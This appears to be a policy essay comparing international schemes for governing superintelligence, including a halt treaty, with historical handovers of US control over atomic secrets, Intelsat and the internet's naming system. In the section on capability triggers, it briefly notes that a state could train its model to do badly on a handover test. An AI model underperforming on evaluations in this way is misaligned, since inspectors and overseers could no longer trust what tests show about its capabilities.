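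Governments and AI companies showed interest in UN involvement in September 2026, but nothing they proposed came close to a joint project to build AGI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump, however, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

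*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Those precedents are more encouraging for inspections and common rules than for a joint project, because countries building AI together would have to share a laboratory's most dangerous secrets, while inspectors need to know only what it is doing. If rival countries supplied the project's staff, the model's weights would be very hard to protect.

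Another proposal in Forethought's series calls for a global meeting but not a joint project to build AI. Once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Foreign governments would be consulted before superintelligence existed, when their consent would still matter. But the treaties would have to be drafted in a month when they would normally take years, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work.

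### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The remaining alternative is for nobody to build superintelligence yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for this from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with misaligned AI. It proposes a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have a strong record of solving alignment problems.

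The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in Intelsat for AGI. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to sites that inspectors could visit. At full speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

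That safety margin would shrink as researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after about 4.2 years, and could then be trained without any inspection. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well, and would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

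In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) makes a similar case. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments could monitor a ban because few companies make advanced chips and because large data centres are visible from space. Miotti also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty. They think a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

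The halt would begin with even fewer governments in charge than MacAskill's project. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, decide only by agreement, and each have a veto over the treaty's technical staff. They could admit other countries later. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions or, eventually, attempts to disrupt their laboratories. Two governments that Brazilians had no part in choosing could forbid a Brazilian scientist from pursuing a line of research.

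Even so, the treaty's council would claim narrower authority. It would decide which training runs and research were too dangerous, but would not direct a superintelligence that could reshape every economy. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a halt comes closer to what an emergency can justify without consent. But if they exaggerate it, the treaty would deny poor countries medicines and growth for decades on the judgment of two rich and powerful states.

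Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring chips and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. That is a strong reply for people who fear a private monopoly, but it is less reassuring to Chinese dissidents, whose government would gain an international justification for watching scientists more closely.

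Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, although support is growing. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and Britain. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes an American bill that would impose a permanent ban and create a cabinet-level department to enforce it. A national ban would bind only the country that passed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

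### How the four compare

The table compares the proposals by the standards that supporters of a national project usually apply, and by the risk that power would pass to new holders. The judgements are rough because nobody has tried any of the proposals with AI.

| | Representation | Speed | Security | Feasibility | Risk of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine governments on major decisions, with one dominant | Fast for ordinary decisions | More sites and insiders to guard than a national project | Low, unless allies bargain together | High, because it seeks a monopoly and the United States has a majority |
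| Middle-power project | Its members only | May never catch up | New sites in several countries | Moderate, but it needs American chips | Low, unless it takes the lead |
| UN-led project | Nearly every government, though not people equally | Slow | Rivals would share the most dangerous secrets | Very low | High if the UN has a monopoly and weak checks |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | The United States and China first | Slow to agree, then quick to stop a project | No superintelligence to steal, but secret projects are a danger | Low at present | Two governments control chips and research |

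Intelsat for AGI would be more legitimate than an American project if the founders' test survived and the off-switches worked. Eight other governments would have agreed to it, and several of them could stop the United States from changing the AI's loyalties. But most of the world would still be banned from training its own models and would have no real power over the body that imposed the ban.

The main problem with a wider project is that adding governments does not always make people safer. A monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous whoever held it, and a UN board that escaped its members' control could dominate them as thoroughly as a president could. A project run by middle powers avoids a monopoly but increases competition. A halt to development avoids both the monopoly and the added competition for as long as it holds.

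Governments could also combine these proposals or adopt them in sequence. Middle powers could start pooling computing power now, which would strengthen their bargaining position whether they later sought a place in an American project or a treaty with both superpowers. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending a halt might be a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. A halt would then give the countries outside the Executive Council time to negotiate votes in that project before anyone could use a superintelligence as leverage.

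## Has a country given up sole control that was meant to be temporary?

A halt or a joint project would require governments to agree before anyone had superintelligence. Many supporters of a national project want one country to take sole control first and leave the agreement for later. Their case is easier to accept if such control does end.

President Truman made a similar promise on 9 August 1945, three days after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. In a speech reproduced by the history website Bunk, he said that the countries with the secret of the atomic bomb would not share it until there was a way to control the bomb. "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force," he said. A trustee looks after something for other people and eventually has to answer to them. The United States has since also held temporary control of two peaceful technologies, satellite communications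 and the internet's naming system.

### Britain's share in the bomb

Britain started a serious atomic bomb programme before the United States did, then moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In return, it got the agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943. Under Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country could use the bomb against a third country, or tell a third country about it, without the other's consent, which on paper gave Britain a veto over American use. But the agreement entitled Britain to information about large plants only where sharing it would speed up the project, and it let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

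A State Department memorandum by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes what happened next. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides chose to end it. In November 1945 Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this covered help with the reactors Britain wanted to build. Truman replied that it covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

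American negotiators also cited the United Nations talks on international control as a reason not to share control with an ally. They objected that they would have to register any new agreement with the UN, which might upset the talks.

Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret.

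Britain's main leverage was uranium. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, and Britain got information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

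### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for worldwide control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. According to Atomic Archive's text of *The Baruch Plan* (1946), countries would first agree on a system of control, set punishments for breaking its rules and put the system into effective operation. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to make them. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The plan left a later charter to fix the stages of the transition and set no date for American disarmament.

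Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal a great deal before the United States gave up anything important. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States could have walked away after seeing the results. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium and thorium. They would have had to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

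Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council. His proposal was just as one-sided, since only the United States had any bombs. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

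Soviet officials had understandable objections, since inspectors could have found targets for an American attack and the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from Soviet records his warning that one side's atomic bombs might meet "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" from the other.

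But a fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were several independent reasons for the plan to fail. One was that the Soviets would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their survival.

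American officials did not feel much urgency either. Many thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium to build a bomb soon, and one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. By then the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100. Some American generals had wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. But the public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in response.

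### Intelsat

Communications satellites are the best precedent for supporters of temporary custody. In the early 1960s the United States had a large technical lead and could have built a worldwide system alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they couldn't. According to Forethought, they instead accepted terms that favoured the United States in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger.

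The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which governments began signing in August 1964, gave members votes in proportion to their share of the investment. Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 American law, managed the system and held the American share, which started at about 61%. Later members could receive no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1%, but that would have allowed the American share to fall to 49.9%, below the 50.5% floor that Forethought also gives.

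The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States needed some European support. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

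The agreement also had an unusually specific renegotiation clause:

- The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and its report had to represent "all shades of opinion".
- The United States had to call a conference within three months of the report.
- Members would try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970.
- Whatever the new terms were, they had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to help set general policy.

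The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, on schedule. But governments did not settle the text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, about three years late. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Intelsat took over its own management from Comsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also got an assembly with one vote per country and a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

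The United States could legally have prevented all this by refusing to ratify the replacement agreement. The interim agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until the replacement took effect. That required approval from two-thirds of the members, who also had to hold two-thirds of the investment shares, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). The United States held more than half the shares, so without its approval the replacement could not have taken effect and the United States would have kept its majority.

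It had several reasons not to hold on to its majority by a legal technicality. It had already made the early decisions it cared about most, such as the type of satellite. It needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. It also wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War, and holding on would have done the opposite. It was not giving up a weapon, because armed forces had their own satellites.

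### The internet's naming system

The internet's naming system translates names that people can remember into the numbers that computers use. Its top level is a short file called the root zone, which lists where computers can find the directories for endings such as .com and .fr. Until 2016, nobody could change that file without authorisation from the US Commerce Department, the same department that cut off foreign access to Fable in 2026. In principle, the department could have refused to update a country's entry.

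In June 1998 the department promised to hand the system over to a private non-profit organisation, and intended to do so by 30 September 2000 at the latest. Later that year it signed an agreement with a new organisation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). But when the deadline came, the department extended the agreement, and it kept doing so for years.

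In 2005 the US government announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone. A few months later, at a UN summit, Brazil, China, Iran and others pressed for control by governments collectively. The summit created a forum for discussion but left American oversight in place. In 2009 the department gave up its general supervision of ICANN, but not its authority over the root zone.

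In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how widely the United States spied on internet users abroad. The revelations made any special American role much harder to defend, even though the spying had not depended on the root zone. That October the heads of ICANN and several other technical bodies called for a faster move to global oversight, and Brazil announced an international conference on the subject. In March 2014, a month before the conference, the Commerce Department said it would give up its role. One condition was that no government or intergovernmental body could take its place.

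Congress nearly stopped the transfer by barring the department from spending money on it two years in a row, and the department extended ICANN's contract from September 2015 to September 2016. Four states then sued to block the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas denied their request hours before the contract expired. American oversight ended on 1 October 2016, 16 years after the original deadline.

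Foreign governments did not gain the control of the internet's naming system that the United States gave up. They advise ICANN's board, while internet companies, technical experts and user groups share the power to remove its members. The United States still has legal authority over ICANN because the organisation is incorporated in California.

### What went with a handover

| Case | Promised date | What happened | What outsiders could threaten |
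|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing atomic work with Britain | Immediately after the war | Congress stopped it in 1946, and it resumed fully in 1958 | To keep their uranium |
| The Baruch Plan | None | No handover, and a Soviet test ended the monopoly in 1949 | To build their own bomb |
| Intelsat | 1 January 1970 | New terms began on 12 February 1973 | To refuse ground stations and, later, to build rival satellites |
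| Internet names | 30 September 2000 | Oversight ended on 1 October 2016 | To build a rival system or give the job to a UN agency |

The United States lost little in the two cases where it gave up control. It remained Intelsat's largest member, and ICANN stayed in California. Giving up the bomb would have meant losing what many officials saw as the country's main protection against the Soviet army.

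Both handovers also went to organisations that were already operating. Intelsat had been running satellites for years, and ICANN had 18 years' experience with internet names. The authority Baruch proposed did not yet exist, so the United States would have been giving its most powerful weapon to a body with no experience.

Outsiders' threats are harder to interpret. The Soviet threat to build a bomb was by far the most serious, but the United States made no concessions in response, partly because American officials underestimated it. Britain used its uranium to obtain some information, but not a share of control. The threats to build rival satellites and a rival naming system were weaker, but the United States had less to lose by giving way. A threat seems to work best when the country in control believes it and would lose little by conceding.

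Setting a date helped end temporary US control of Intelsat, where the date came with a report, a conference and minimum terms for the permanent arrangement. A date did little to end US control of the internet's domain name system until the 2013 disclosures about US surveillance changed the politics.

Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. All are American, and the two in which the United States refused to give up control both involved a weapon. The Baruch Plan also faced a hostile superpower and had no deadline, and any of these differences could explain why it failed. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly warn against drawing a rule from the Baruch Plan alone, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. Adding the Panama Canal to the cases would make fixed dates look much more reliable. The United States signed treaties in 1977 to hand the canal to Panama at the end of 1999 and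 did so on the agreed day, although American control of the canal was not originally meant to be temporary.

### If the holder were far ahead

Most of these conditions would weaken or disappear if the holder had a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then credibly threaten to build a competing system. The holder might still want foreign factories or minerals for a while, as the United States wanted ground stations and uranium, but that need would shrink as its own production grew.

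Whether the leader's advantage is growing or shrinking matters even more. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans had good reason to accept poor terms and wait. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if its lead in AI is growing. Other countries would also be foolish to offer it, because they would have less and less to bargain with.

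Nuclear weapons gave countries that were behind a way to catch up, which AI may not do. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Union did not need to match the American arsenal to become safe from it. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power, so a country that is behind might remain at the leader's mercy even while making rapid progress.

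A country with sole control of advanced AI could still choose to share control out of goodwill. The United States decided to share its satellite system in the 1960s without much pressure from its allies, and a country made rich by superintelligence could afford to be generous. But the main motive of the United States was to win support against the Soviet Union, and a country without rivals would not have that motive.

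American democracy would not necessarily help foreigners either. Congress cut Britain off from nuclear information in 1946 and tried to stop the internet handover 70 years later. In both cases it was doing its job, because its members answer to American voters. Roosevelt's promise to Churchill shows how little a president's word may bind Congress or the next president.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date changes what happens if nobody acts. Intelsat's interim rules continued until members replaced them, so delay helped the United States. The last internet contract had an expiry date, so opponents of the handover needed a new law or a court order to stop it, and they got neither in time. If the handover had needed a vote in favour, Congress would probably have blocked it.

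But the Commerce Department had renewed earlier agreements when they ran out, so an end date is a weak limit if the holder can extend it alone. A stronger clause would require other countries' consent to any extension. The holder might call that reckless if the date fell in the middle of a crisis, so the clause could allow one short extension without consent.

Choosing the expiry date is also hard. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a two-year term would contain 20 years of progress at today's pace. And when the law lapsed, the chips and model weights would stay where they were. Expiry would be more convincing if the machines stopped working without fresh approval from abroad, as under Bostrom's proposal for foreign cryptographic keys. But a determined host country might bypass the lock.

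### Renegotiation clauses

Intelsat's clause is a good model because it set a timetable, named who had to call the conference and ruled out some results in advance. Its main weakness was that the old terms stayed in force if talks were prolonged. Drafters could fix this by making the terms worse for the country in control each year that talks continue.

Intelsat for AGI would give the United States 52% of the votes. Suppose it lost four percentage points to other members for every year without a permanent agreement. It would lose its majority after one year, and after five it would have 32%, too little to block a decision that needs two-thirds. The schedule would give the United States a reason to settle early, but it would give the other members a reason to wait. A country could still ignore the votes if it controlled the machines, so the schedule would have to take effect before its lead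 became decisive.

### Triggers tied to capability

A capability trigger starts a handover when AI reaches an agreed level, whatever the date, so no one has to guess how fast AI will progress. Forethought's proposed convention works this way and would begin with a one-month American pause.

The 1946 law shows what can go wrong when the country that holds a technology also judges whether the condition for sharing it has been met. Congress never declared that adequate safeguards existed. Instead it made exceptions, starting with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the US to share some atomic secrets with other nations if the president approved and Congress's atomic energy committee was informed. A version of the original condition is still in *42 USC 2161*, eight decades after Congress first wrote it. A promise to share superintelligence "once it is safe" could go unfulfilled for just as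 long, because there will always be some remaining danger to cite as a reason to wait.

A trigger that starts the handover is safer for outsiders than a condition the holder must meet before it gives up control. Even with a trigger, the holder could keep its best model unreleased, train it to do badly on the test or dispute the result, so inspectors from several countries would need access to its internal models. The treaty could also set a final date for the handover in case the trigger is never met, as "Intelsat for AGI" proposes. The trigger would have to take effect well before superintelligence, because once a model could give its owner a decisive advantage, other countries might have no way to insist on the handover.

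The American report on which Baruch based his plan had a more promising idea, which was to spread atomic plants across several countries so that none would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. A national AI project could likewise put data centres, and parts of the key needed to unlock its model weights, in other countries from the start. Ending the country's custody of the AI would then depend much less on that country's cooperation. But the project would no longer be under one country's sole control, and it would lose some of the speed and secrecy that its supporters wanted.
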